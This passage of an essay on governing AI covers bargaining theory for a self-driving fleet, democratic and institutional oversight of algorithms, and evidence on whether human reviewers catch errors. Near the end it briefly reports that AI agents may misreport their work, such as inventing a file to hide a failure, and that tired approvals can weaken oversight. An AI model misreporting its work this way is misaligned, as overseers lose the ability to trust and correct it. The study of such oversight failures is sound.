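Negotiating separately for each role an AI plays makes the task smaller. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, while an AI assistant should promote its user's interests but refuse to harm other people on the user's behalf. Each role has its own stakeholders. Copyright holders, for example, have a stake in writing assistants but not in how cars brake. Stakeholders also need not have equal votes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might get a veto over a writing assistant copying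 their work, even if most users want copies.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues claim several practical advantages for this approach. Largely self-interested parties can take part, because each expects to gain from the agreement and well-designed institutions deter them from backing out later. The AI system needs to learn a limited set of rules, which is easier than inferring the preferences of everyone alive. Members of the public can debate general standards without understanding every engineering detail. People can also agree without sharing a common scale of value, so passengers and pedestrians could settle on B even if one of them still believed that A was right and another that C was.

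Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer these arguments in support of a research programme and say they do not mean them to be decisive. The claim that people will find it easier to agree on standards than on a scale of value is plausible, but they may still fail to agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this would do little harm if a system has little effect on outsiders, because each party can run its own system as it likes. Where the effects on outsiders are large, as with cars, failure to agree could lead to conflict or exploitation, though they hope the parties would at least agree on minimal safety standards. They also propose that a system could follow norms that people *would* agree to, without anyone having to bring those people together.

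Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) develop that proposal in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*. They treat direct negotiation among everyone affected as the ideal, but it is too slow and expensive for most decisions. An AI system could instead simulate the negotiation, or follow a rule that stands in for the result of an earlier negotiation. A rule is the easiest to apply, but it can give the wrong answer in an unusual case. For example, a town may ban noise after 10 pm to protect people's sleep. If every neighbour is invited to a New Year's Eve party and agrees to the noise, enforcing the ban protects nobody.

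To test the trade-off, Levine and colleagues gave language models 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a protected file belonging to a research collaborator whom nobody can reach. In half of the cases, following the usual rule was right, while in the other half, breaking it would benefit everyone involved. Models told to reason from rules wrote short answers but did badly on the second half. Models told to simulate a negotiation were almost always right but wrote the most. When a model first had to choose between the two methods according to the stakes and how unusual the case was, its results fell between the two.

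The experiment shows that a model can use a simple or a more demanding method of moral reasoning on request, and can often identify when the more demanding one is worthwhile. It is weaker evidence about real agreement, because Levine and colleagues wrote the correct answers themselves, based on what they thought an ideal negotiation would produce, and the absent collaborator never gave an opinion. A simulated agreement may be a good guess about what people would accept, but they have not accepted it and could object when they find out.

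### Bargaining over the fleet

To say what an ideal negotiation would produce, Levine and colleagues use a solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can both gain by cooperating, but in more than one way. He assumed that both are highly rational, know each other's preferences and bargain equally well. Each measures a deal by how much better it is than having no deal at all. Nash then set three conditions on the outcome:

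- the parties do not choose a deal if another one would be better for both of them;
- if some of the deals that they did not choose become unavailable, their choice stays the same;
- if their situations are symmetrical, they gain equally.

Only one rule meets all of these conditions. If *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the parties' utilities under a deal, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are their utilities without one, they should choose the deal with the highest value of

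(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂).

To prove this, Nash chose units in which the deal with the highest product gives each party a gain of 1. No available deal can then have gains totaling more than 2, because a lottery between it and the highest-product deal would have a product above 1. All the available deals therefore fit inside a symmetrical square with one side along the line where the gains add up to 2. If every deal in the square were available, the parties would have to choose the one where each gains 1, since their gains must be equal and no other deal can be better for both. Removing the deals that are not actually available does not change their choice.

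In the fleet example, the parties are passengers and pedestrians, and each group's gain is the number of its members a deal would save. The city will keep the self-driving cars off the roads until the groups agree, so without a deal people keep using ordinary cars. Suppose first that ordinary cars kill 45 people in each group every year. Then suppose that car owners have bought heavy vehicles, which protect the people inside but do more damage to anyone they hit, so ordinary traffic kills 40 passengers and 60 pedestrians a year.

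| Setting | Lives saved if no deal means 45/45 | Product | Lives saved if no deal means 40/60 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 and 5 | 175 | 30 and 20 | 600 |
| B | 17 and 17 | 289 | 12 and 32 | 384 |
| C | 5 and 30 | 150 | 0 and 45 | 0 |

Nash's rule picks B in the first city and A in the second, although the three settings are the same in both.

Nash's theory allows the parties to mix options, for example by tossing a coin, but the city insisted on one setting for every car. This ruled out using setting A in half the cars and C in the other half, in which case about 25 passengers and 27.5 pedestrians would die each year, fewer of each than under B. Nash's proof therefore does not strictly apply, although his formula can still rank the three settings.

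The formula has an advantage over adding up deaths because it does not require anyone to compare a passenger's death with a pedestrian's. Counting each pedestrian death twice doubles all three products, so their order stays the same. This suits contractualists, who doubt that people will ever agree on a common scale.

Conditions other than Nash's are also reasonable. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that another set of four axioms leads to a different unique solution. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes their solution as giving each party the same share of its largest possible gain, and contrasts it with an egalitarian rule that maximises the smallest gain. Exact equality is impossible with only three settings, but the parties can choose the setting under which the smaller share is largest. Both rules then choose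 B in the first city and A in the second, as Nash's does.

An "equal loss" rule, one of the bargaining solutions surveyed in *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026), instead compares each party's result with the best it could have had and tries to make the shortfalls equal. The best results are 10 deaths for passengers and 15 for pedestrians. Under setting B, 18 more passengers and 13 more pedestrians die than in those best cases, while A kills 25 more pedestrians and C kills 30 more passengers. B therefore comes closest to equal shortfalls in both cities. But this rule compares deaths in one group directly with deaths in the other, so the parties would need the common scale that Nash's formula avoids. Researchers who build such rules into AI systems leave the choice open. *Beyond Predictions* (2025), for example, offers Nash's formula alongside several others in its framework for decisions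 with many stakeholders. The parties would therefore have to agree on a rule as well as a setting.

### When one side can better afford to walk away

The heavy vehicles show a serious weakness in the case for negotiation. They made pedestrians worse off before bargaining began, and the pedestrians got a worse deal as a result. Under setting A, 40 pedestrians and 10 passengers die, compared with 28 of each under B. The passengers got A, the setting they preferred, because their cars had become more dangerous to other people. If the vehicles had only protected the people inside, so that ordinary traffic killed 40 passengers and 45 pedestrians, Nash's rule would still have picked B, by 204 to 150 for A and 0 for C.

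Setting A causes the fewest deaths in total, so someone who cares only about the total would welcome this result. The objection is that the agreement reflects what each side can fall back on, which may have nothing to do with what it deserves. In his paper, Nash considered only situations in which neither party can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. That excludes this case, because drivers endanger pedestrians without asking them. Most disputes about externalities also fail to meet this condition.

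Fallbacks matter in real negotiations as well as in formulas. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950), Nash derived his solution a second way, by modelling how the parties negotiate. His theory can therefore be read as predicting what rational people will settle for, which may not be fair. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* explains that patience gives a party bargaining power when two parties take turns making offers. The paper also notes that designers of AI systems have to specify a fallback for each party, but usually leave it implicit. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, calls the fallback the "status quo". A designer who uses the status quo without thinking about it would carry any existing injustice into the agreement.

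Contractualists reply that the starting position must itself be fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats descriptions of the initial situation and of the parties as the two fundamental elements of a social contract. Levine and colleagues require an agreement to be free from deception, manipulation and coercion. That may be too weak for this case, because the owners of the heavy vehicles did not lie to the pedestrians or threaten them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider two stricter tests. The first, which they associate with David Gauthier and Ken Binmore, requires everyone to benefit compared with an originally fair bargaining position. The second, which they draw from John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon and find more promising, requires the terms to be justifiable to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. A pedestrian could reasonably reject setting A, since it looks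 generous only because heavy vehicles had already put her in danger.

In the fleet example, the reply works if the groups calculate their gains from a baseline of 45 deaths each, as though the heavy vehicles had never arrived. Nash's rule then selects B. The passengers still have a reason to sign, because B kills 28 of them a year, compared with 40 in ordinary traffic.

But the reply requires someone to decide what a fair starting position is before the bargaining starts, so agreement cannot be the only thing that justifies the result. Rawls's veil of ignorance does not solve this problem. Leben's chooser picks B from behind the veil because its worst outcome is the least bad. Harsanyi's chooser, who expects to be anyone with equal probability and accepts the gamble, picks A. Contractualists need an argument for preferring one chooser to the other, and passengers and pedestrians could disagree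 about that argument too.

Another response is to strengthen the weaker side. To address the imbalance between large AI providers and scattered consumers, *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes intermediaries that would bargain for thousands of people at once and pay a provider according to how much its customers benefited. This could help the passengers, whose fares the company needs, but pedestrians pay no fares and so have nothing to withhold. Giving pedestrians a veto would not help much either, because they can already refuse any deal, and if they do, 60 of them die each year.

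It would help them more to change what happens without a deal. If the city banned the heaviest vehicles, ordinary traffic might go back to killing 45 people in each group, and Nash's rule would pick B without anyone having to imagine a fairer past. Such a ban might even be necessary if heavy vehicles protected their occupants so well that ordinary traffic killed only 20 passengers a year, along with 60 pedestrians. Setting B would then kill more passengers than having no deal, so self-interested passengers would refuse it, however fair it was. Both groups would voluntarily accept A, but no other setting. B would require a public authority to ban the heavy vehicles first or impose the setting itself.

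## Positions that rely on public institutions or experts instead

When heavy vehicles made ordinary traffic deadly enough for pedestrians, fair terms for the self-driving fleet depended on a public authority stepping in. If an authority can impose a setting in that case, perhaps it should decide from the start, without negotiation. Several writers with similar views agree with Rahwan that having a person watch the system is not enough, but they would rely on elected bodies, regulators or better-designed oversight instead of an agreement among the people affected.

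### Approval before use

Ben Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight for algorithms that help government agencies make decisions about individuals, such as whether to release a defendant before trial. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policy documents and concluded that most people cannot do the checking that human oversight policies expect of them. Under his proposal, an agency could use an algorithm in high-stakes decisions only after justifying it in writing and winning democratic approval.

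Green would require an agency to show first that an algorithm belongs in the decision at all. He argues that governments should ban uses that cross what he calls red lines, including police facial recognition. He would still find it unacceptable if officers caught every false match, because he objects to the surveillance itself, which could do more harm if the system became more accurate.

If a use crosses no red line, the agency considers how much the decision depends on individual judgment. Judges and social workers are supposed to apply the same rules to everyone and also respond to each person's circumstances, and these aims conflict. An algorithm follows rules set in advance, so it is better suited to decisions that need little individual judgment. The agency also considers how trustworthy the algorithm is. Green requires rigorous tests of its accuracy and fairness at the task in question,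 and access to its code, training data and development process. The evidence must be stronger when an error would do more harm.

| | The decision needs little discretion | The decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm is less trustworthy | People mainly or wholly decide; the algorithm may help if rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| The algorithm is more trustworthy | The algorithm mainly or wholly decides | People mainly or wholly decide; the algorithm may help if rigorous research shows a benefit |

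If the agency wants people and the algorithm to work together, it must also show that they can. Green would start with laboratory experiments on laypeople, which are quick and carry little risk, and then test the practitioners who would use the algorithm. For example, an agency could give judges a set of old case files, some with risk scores and some without, and compare their decisions. If the scores did not improve the decisions, the agency could not use them. Green wants officials to assume that human oversight will fail unless the agency proves otherwise. After adoption, the agency would have to monitor how its staff use the algorithm, for instance by checking whether their overrides differ by race.

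The second stage is democratic review. Green's model for cities is an ordinance that Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed in 2018. A city department that wants to use a surveillance technology must publish a report on the technology's proposed uses and impacts and on how the department would govern it. The City Council discusses the report at a public meeting and approves or rejects the proposal. For state and federal agencies, Green suggests a process like the "notice and comment" that American agencies follow when they make regulations. The agency announces its proposal, takes public comments and explains how the final version responds to them. Courts often review whether the agency did respond to the comments.

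Under a process like Cambridge's, the operator in the fleet example would have to convince the council, which could refuse outright. The pedestrians, who had little to bargain with in a stakeholder agreement, would not have to offer the operator anything. Refusal would not have to preserve the status quo either, since Green points out that an agency can pursue other reforms. But the council does not need the consent of the people affected. It could approve a risk score that nearly every defendant opposes, because defendants are a small and unpopular group of voters.

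The two models of review also differ in strength. In Cambridge, an elected body decides on a department's proposal. Under notice and comment, the agency that wants the algorithm also makes the final decision, so it can answer the objections and go ahead. Green admits that robust public participation remains an open challenge. His process applies only to government, so a bank or a carmaker would need no approval unless a legislature extended the requirement to private companies.

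### Choosing and checking the overseers

Green's process determines whether an agency may rely on human overseers, but someone still has to appoint them and check their work. Johann Laux, a lecturer at the Oxford Internet Institute, addresses this problem in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023). He borrows an idea from Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions. They hold regular elections and let courts review what officials do, in case those officials are incompetent or corrupt. Citizens can then risk trusting the government because they have some protection if it lets them down. Laux wants to design AI oversight the same way, above all in public institutions.

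He distinguishes people who help to make a decision from people who correct it afterwards. A doctor who weighs an AI system's treatment suggestion provides what he calls first-degree oversight, while an auditor who later examines the hospital's records provides second-degree oversight. Either may lack the necessary skill or have the wrong incentives. The doctor may be too tired to form her own view, and the auditor may be lenient with a developer in the hope of being hired again.

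Laux condenses Sztompka's twelve democratic principles into six. Three of them concern what an institution owes the public. It should justify its choice of overseers with evidence that they can do the job, be open about how the oversight works and how well it performs, and let people appeal or go to court when it fails. The other three concern how to arrange the overseers themselves:

- *Periodical mandates.* Auditors rotate, so that none of them comes to depend on one developer's business.
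- *Collective decisions.* Several people decide together, which makes it harder for one dishonest or biased person to determine the result.
- *Limited competence.* No oversight body has unlimited powers, and bodies with similar technical skill check one another.

These principles can conflict. An auditor who has to leave after a few years takes her knowledge of the system with her, so Laux would combine rotation with a minimum standard of competence. The AI Act's rule that two people must confirm certain biometric matches may guard against a careless or corrupt official, but two people are too few to gain much from pooling their judgments, so Laux recommends adding a third if the aim is better judgment. Larger groups can still polarise or amplify their members' mistakes.

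Laux expects all of the applicable principles to improve overseers' incentives, but is less certain about their effect on competence. An honest auditor may still fail to understand the system, so he also wants institutions to test overseers. He thought it would be a stretch to read a duty to run such tests into the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act. He suggests that technical standards should at least oblige organisations to disclose how well their overseers perform. The Act itself requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, but *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context, which also cause the bias.

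An institution needs a standard of success to test an overseer. The standard is easy enough to set if the aim is to prevent deaths and injuries, but if the aim is fairness, someone must first decide what a fair result would be. Laux warns that the kind of written justification Green wants may create an illusion of certainty about such values. For example, a welfare agency could choose the definition of fairness on which its reviewers do best, then use it to show that they make an algorithm's decisions "fairer". Both proposals can expose an overseer who fails to meet a standard, but neither explains who should choose the standard when people disagree about it.

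### What experts can decide

One answer is to let experts choose. Walter Lippmann made a classic argument for limiting the public's role in *The Phantom Public* (1925). As Rahwan presents it, no layperson can be fully informed about every side of every policy question. Even experts are laypeople outside their own fields, so a doctor is in no position to set monetary policy. The public should therefore limit itself to checking how those in power use force. It can do this without mastering the details, because experts, pundits and journalists who disagree with one another will explain the issues in terms it can understand.

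The argument for relying on experts seems stronger for AI than for many other subjects. *Democratizing AI Governance* (Ter-Minassian, 2025) sets out the case for expert leadership before arguing for combining expertise with public participation. Scientists establish facts by testing them, and a majority vote cannot make a false claim true. The public often hears exaggerated accounts of AI's dangers or benefits, which makes proposals harder to judge. AI also develops faster than democratic bodies can deliberate, and some urgent decisions may not be able to wait. Ter-Minassian compares this to the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments imposed lockdowns on the advice of epidemiologists without waiting for public opinion.

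But the lockdowns also show the limits of expertise. An epidemiologist could estimate how many infections closing the schools would prevent, but had no special knowledge of how many months of schooling a child should give up to prevent them. Rahwan relies on this difference in his reply to Lippmann. He argues that experts can inform the public's values but cannot dictate them, and that those values must influence how people judge the experts' performance.

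The same holds for a regulator who is an expert on the self-driving fleet. If she picks setting A on "technical" grounds because it causes the fewest deaths in total, she has made a value judgment without admitting it.

Rahwan's reply, like his case against the operator, leaves open who should choose instead. He describes norms as the product of many social and evolutionary forces, but this does not provide a procedure for writing a car's software. A legislature could decide that no group should bear a disproportionate share of the deaths, and leave a regulator to work out the braking distances. Lippmann's public could accept this arrangement, since it could still remove a government that abused its power. Ter-Minassian argues that many decisions about AI depend on effects that ordinary people can understand, such as losing a job or some privacy, and need less technical knowledge than people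 might assume.

Another problem with relying on experts is that many of them work for the companies that need regulating. *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes a friendly United States Senate hearing in 2023 at which, by one journalist's account, politicians seemed happy to let AI companies draft their own rules. The chapter accepts that regulators need to hear from industry. A company's influence becomes regulatory capture when it leads to rules that unjustly put private interests ahead of public ones, and outsiders may struggle to notice this if only the company's engineers understand the rules.

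### Elected legislatures and the second vote

If experts should not choose the values, elected representatives are the obvious alternative. Rahwan himself writes that modern societies are "(in theory)" already society-in-the-loop systems run by humans. Someone who thinks elections work reasonably well may doubt that AI needs a separate social contract. Parliaments already make laws on product safety, discrimination and privacy, and can do the same for AI.

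In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, Himmelreich (2022) objects to involving more people in more decisions about AI. He argues that such participation does not meet any real demand for legitimacy and overlaps with existing governance structures. It also uses up resources, which he thinks leads to injustices. In the fleet example, pedestrians with two jobs and small children probably could not spend their evenings in meetings about braking distances.

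Another worry about equality is that stakeholder negotiations would favour people who are already organised. Every adult citizen in the city has one vote for the council. If a pedestrians' association also gets a seat in the negotiations between the company and the passengers, its members have a say through both the council and the association. People with a weaker or less obvious interest, such as shopkeepers who would gain from cheaper deliveries, may have no association and so only one say. A lobby that lost the election could also use its seat to win back part of what the voters had refused it.

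This objection assumes that elections give people reasonable control over AI. *Democratizing AI from a Sociotechnical Perspective* replies that those who trust in outside democratic control underestimate how much AI influences democratic processes. If a news-filtering algorithm, to use Rahwan's example, shapes what millions of voters believe, it also shapes their choice of the legislators who are supposed to regulate it. Elections also give voters only imprecise control, because someone who votes for a council over its housing policy tells it nothing about how late a self-driving car may brake.

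*Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, a *Harvard Law Review* chapter, proposes to supplement elections with co-governance, in which citizens share power with elected officials. It adopts an existing definition, which requires that citizens hold some of the authority to make the decision, have some power over the agenda, and meet regularly over months or years. A referendum does not qualify, because participation ends with the vote. Local government does not qualify either if residents only elect it. The chapter argues that everyone should have a part in governing AI because everyone will feel its effects.

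The chapter's most developed example is Porto Alegre in Brazil, where citizens decided how to spend more than 10% of the city's budget. Each year over 14,000 people attended neighbourhood meetings and regional and thematic assemblies, where they negotiated priorities for infrastructure and basic services. The local legislature then approved their choices, and citizens' groups monitored whether the city carried them out. The chapter cites research that found less corruption and less capture as a result.

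Porto Alegre is a partial answer to the objection about a second vote, because the elected legislature kept the final say. But only about 1% of the city's 1.3 million people took part, and they were self-selected. A budget is also easier to divide than a braking rule. One district can get a clinic this year and another can get drains the next, but passengers and pedestrians have to live with the same braking setting at the same time.

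Selecting citizens by lot reduces the advantage of organised groups. In 2019 France convened 150 people, chosen by lot to reflect the country's diversity, to propose ways of cutting greenhouse gas emissions. Ter-Minassian recounts that they learned from experts over seven sessions and produced 149 proposals. The President had promised to pass these on "without a filter" to a referendum, to parliament or directly into regulation. The government's 2021 climate law drew on the proposals but weakened several of the most important ones, and most of the 149 never took effect in their original form.

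Anyone who wants co-governance of AI has to choose between two risks. If the legislature can rewrite what citizens decide, citizens may end up only giving advice, as they did in France. If it cannot, a small group that nobody elected can overrule the people's representatives. The chapter does not settle how to divide the power, but it lists possible mechanisms, including citizens' assemblies, liaison officers who work with local communities, and something like notice and comment. Notice and comment does not meet the chapter's own definition of co-governance, because commenters have no authority over the decision. The American government's 2024 consultation on openly available AI models, which received 332 comments, falls short for the same reason, though the chapter cites it as a sign that collaboration is already under way.

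### Customers and bystanders

All of these positions assume that somebody outside the company should have a say. A simpler view is that developers should use their own judgment and that unhappy users can leave. A company whose cars kill too many passengers will lose business to a safer rival, and it will learn this sooner than it would from any council. This may be enough governance for a product that affects only the people who choose it, such as a program that recommends films.

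Competition does not work for pedestrians, who are not customers and so cannot take their business elsewhere. It may even make their position worse. Suppose two companies offered rides in the city, one using setting A and the other using B. Passengers who knew the figures and cared mainly about their own safety would choose A, which kills 10 passengers a year, over B, which kills 28. The company using B would then have to switch to A or lose its customers, and 12 more pedestrians would die each year.

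## Can individual overseers catch errors, and should they carry the blame?

Someone has to notice when an AI system breaks the terms set for it, no matter who sets them. Rahwan, Green and Laux all leave at least some of this checking to people, so their proposals depend on how well people do it. Most of the evidence on this concerns risk scores, which estimate how likely a person is to do something, such as miss a court date or default on a loan. The best-known experiments date from before 2020 and used statistical models much simpler than today's AI agents.

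### What governments ask of overseers

Green surveyed 41 policy documents: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance and ten documents about risk scores in American criminal courts and child welfare. He sorted them into three approaches, based on the role they give the human, and found problems with each.

| What the documents do | Number | Example | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
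| Restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means | 20 | The GDPR, and similar laws in countries such as Kenya and Brazil | An agency can avoid the restriction by adding a token reviewer |
| Stress human discretion | 14 | A Canadian directive that reserves the final decision in high-impact federal cases for a person | People tend to overrule algorithms in the wrong cases |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | A Washington State law on facial recognition | None of the documents defines "meaningful", and what they suggest is unlikely to help |

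The documents in the last group suggest that a reviewer should be able to overrule the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information herself. Green replies that judges and other officials can already overrule most high-stakes algorithms, and that this has not improved their decisions. In several experiments, explaining an algorithm's output led people to trust it more even when it was wrong. People also continue to rely on automated systems after training and after explicit instructions to verify the output.

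Automation bias produces two kinds of error. A loan officer makes an error of *omission* if she overlooks a forged payslip because the software raised no alert. She makes an error of *commission* if she refuses an applicant because of a low score, even though the passport in front of her shows that the score used the wrong age.

People can also trust an algorithm too little, especially after seeing it make a mistake. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) notes that the two biases tend to appear in different kinds of task. Studies of automation bias mostly involve diagnosis, such as finding a fault in an aircraft, where a person could in principle discover the truth, while those of algorithm aversion mostly involve forecasts of sales, exam results or arrests, which even the best forecaster will sometimes get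 wrong.

Both biases appear outside the laboratory. London police officers using live facial recognition judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they were, according to research that Green cites. American judges, by contrast, have often overridden algorithmic recommendations. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) describes how Kentucky began requiring a risk score for every pretrial release decision. The score recommended immediate release without bail money for 90% of defendants, but the share whom judges released on those terms rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell back towards its old level.

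A judge who detains someone despite a score low enough for release has not necessarily made a mistake. She may accept less risk than the people who designed the score, and how much risk to accept is a value judgment. Green also reports that judges in several places treated Black defendants more severely than white defendants with the same score, which is harder to defend.

### Predicting who will miss court

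Green and Chen studied how people use a risk score when researchers can check the answers. They built a model to produce the score from the court records of 47,141 American defendants whom judges had released before trial, 29.8% of whom failed to appear in court or were arrested again. The model used five facts about each defendant, including age and number of previous arrests. It was not very accurate, but about as accurate as the scores courts use. Given one defendant who broke the terms of release and one who did not, it would rank the first as riskier about 67% of the time.

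In June 2018 they recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The 554 who passed the attention and comprehension checks each read 25 short profiles and estimated the chance that the defendant would break the terms. A randomly chosen group also saw the model's estimate. To encourage honest answers, Green and Chen paid a bonus for each prediction in proportion to

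1 − (*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the predicted probability and *o* is 1 if the defendant broke the terms and 0 if not. For example, a prediction of 30% earns 0.91 of the maximum bonus if the defendant complies, but only 0.51 if he does not.

Participants who saw the model's estimates made less accurate predictions than the model did, so on average they would have earned more by copying it every time. More confident participants tended to do worse. Participants' opinions of the model's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy on the cases they saw.

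To measure how far the model moved people, Green and Chen compared the two groups' average predictions for the same defendant. If *c* is the average without the model's estimate, *t* is the average with it and *r* is the estimate itself, the model's influence is

(*t* − *c*) / (*r* − *c*).

Influence measures how far people move from their own guess toward the model's estimate. If they guess 30% on their own and 40% after seeing an estimate of 50%, the influence is 0.5. When the model suggested a higher risk than people would have guessed, its influence was 25.9% stronger for Black defendants than for white ones. Participants were also 36.4% more likely to go above the model's estimate if the defendant was Black. They had information about race that the model lacked, so they introduced a bias of their own while using it.

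Later in 2019, Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* added a second task, predicting whether borrowers would repay loans, and tested several ways of presenting the score. The study examined whether people predicted more accurately with the model than without it, relied on it more when it was more accurate, and used it without racial or other bias. Almost every version of the task made predictions more accurate, but no version met the other two standards.

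These results are consistent. A fairly good model can improve the judgment of someone who takes its advice, even if she can't tell when the advice is bad. But an overseer has to be able to tell, since her job is to improve on the model.

However, the experiments tested oversight under difficult conditions. The participants were not judges or loan officers, and in the court experiment their profiles contained the same five facts that the model used, plus race and gender. They could not interview the defendant, call an employer or open a file. A loan officer who finds the mistyped birth year does so by checking a passport that the model was not given.

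### The call screeners of Allegheny County

Staff at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had more information. They decide whether a report of abuse or neglect needs an investigation. From August 2016 their software showed them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records about the family. If the score for the risk that a child would have to leave home reached 18, the software marked the investigation as "mandatory", and a screener who wanted to close the case needed a supervisor's approval.

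The county later found that a technical fault had given the model some wrong inputs, often zeros in place of the real values. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores so they could compare the ones screeners saw with the correct ones. Their data covered 11,802 reports on which the screeners had discretion.

The screeners paid attention to the scores. They investigated about 45% of all reports both before and after the county introduced the tool, but the share rose from 58% to 71% in the highest-risk group. They also seem to have noticed many of the errors. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose scores were too low because of the fault, compared with about 30% of the others. The social workers who then visited the families accepted more than half of the wrongly scored cases for services, compared with 15% of the others.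 This supports the screeners' judgment, because the social workers had met the families.

The screeners were not as good at rejecting false alarms. They investigated 66% of all reports marked as mandatory and 57% of those marked only because of the fault, so they overrode 43% of the false markings but also somewhat under 34% of the correct ones. Some overrides of correct markings may have been sensible too, because the score leaves out what the caller said and whether someone had recently investigated the family.

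De-Arteaga and colleagues found that investigations in the highest-risk group became more common for both Black and white children, with a slightly larger increase for white children. They did not find the racial pattern seen in other settings.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why the screeners did well. Screeners could still open the county's records, which contained the correct information. They had learned the job before the tool existed. The tool also didn't explain its scores, and an explanation might have discouraged screeners from looking at the records themselves. The researchers could not test these reasons separately because they were studying past events.

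Like the mistyped birth year, the fault corrupted the model's inputs while the right data remained where the reviewer could look. The study is therefore good evidence that experienced staff can catch such errors. It is weaker evidence on whether they would notice that the model itself was poor, because De-Arteaga and colleagues used the model's corrected score as the standard for most of their comparisons.

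Access to the right information may not be enough if the reviewer has a preference about the outcome. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing human errors. For violent offences, the judges were more likely to follow a recommendation that was mistakenly too lenient, but tended to discount one that was mistakenly too harsh.

### When a reviewer adds errors

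A reviewer can also overturn decisions that were right. Suppose a bank's credit model makes 1,000 decisions, of which 50 are wrong, and a loan officer reviews them all. She catches 60% of the wrong ones, which removes 30 errors and leaves 20. She also overturns 10% of the 950 correct ones, which adds 95 errors. The bank now has 115 errors instead of 50, even though she caught most of the model's mistakes.

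Let *e* be the share of decisions that the model gets wrong, *c* the share of those that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of correct decisions that she overturns. Her review reduces the number of errors only if

*f* < *c* × *e* / (1 − *e*).

In the example, the limit is 30 of the 950 correct decisions, or about 3.2%. If she overturns more than that, the bank would make fewer errors without her.

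The limit becomes stricter as the model improves. If the model made 200 errors in 1,000 decisions, the same officer would correct 120 and add 80, leaving 40 fewer errors overall. If it made only 10, she would correct 6, so she would reduce errors only if she overturned fewer than 6 of the 990 correct decisions, or about 0.6%. A bank that switches to a better model could therefore find that its reviewer now adds more errors than she corrects, even though she works the same way as before.

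*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger body of evidence that fits this pattern, a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than 100 studies of people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. They fell below that benchmark when the AI alone was better than the human, and exceeded it when it was not. They also did worse on tasks that involved making decisions than on those that involved creating something. A combination can do worse than the AI alone and still beat the human alone, as Green and Chen's participants did.

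Counting errors treats them all as equally bad, which may be wrong. Suppose all 1,000 decisions are refusals. The officer's 30 corrections then give loans to creditworthy people, and the 95 errors she adds give loans to people who probably won't repay. If refusing a creditworthy applicant does four times as much harm as making a bad loan, her corrections prevent as much harm as 120 bad loans would do, and the bank should keep her. She breaks even when a wrongful refusal does a little over three times as much harm as a bad loan. The officer has no special authority to set that ratio, because the bank pays for the bad loans and the applicants suffer from the wrongful refusals.

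### Approving an agent's work

A loan officer reviews one decision at a time, with a file for each, but someone who supervises an AI agent may have to judge a long series of actions while the agent is still working. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper that draws on decades of research into automation, argues that supervising agents can gradually make people worse at supervising them.

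One cause is *approval fatigue*. When agents repeatedly ask for permission to continue, users stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Someone who has approved 80 harmless commands in a row may approve the next one just as quickly, even if it deletes a folder she needs.

Overseers also have too much to read. To understand what an agent is doing, the user may need to follow its plan, written reasoning, choice of tools, instructions to those tools and messages to other agents. A person supervising 20 agents that each ask for approval every ten minutes would have 30 seconds for each request, with no breaks and no time for other work. People in this position take shortcuts. The paper reports that experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. An agent may also give a misleading account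 of its work, for example by inventing a file to hide a failure.

Over a longer period, people can lose the skills they need to check the agent. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an "irony of automation". As a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice but must still step in when the machine cannot handle the work, which is likely to be when the job is hardest. This makes it more pressing to ask, as De-Arteaga and colleagues do, whether new staff who have always had a score would catch the same errors as the Allegheny screeners, who had learned to read the county's records without one.

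Poor supervision could affect later systems. Developers use people's approvals as a sign that an agent did well, and may train new versions on them. If tired users approve confident summaries without checking them, training could favour agents that write confident summaries over agents that do careful work.

The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. Research on automation in cockpits and control rooms supports the claims about attention and practice. The evidence on AI agents includes users' own reports and a few early studies, and the effect on training is a prediction. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* does not estimate how many harmful actions tired users let through. It considers the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Its reply is that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent acts, and the user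 has to keep track of a plan already under way. This distinction seems fair for an agent that can send money or delete data, but less so for one that drafts text for the user to read.

In the loan example, an officer too tired to disagree with the model catches no errors and adds none. The bank still makes 50 wrong decisions, but its records now show that a person approved each of them.

### Better working conditions

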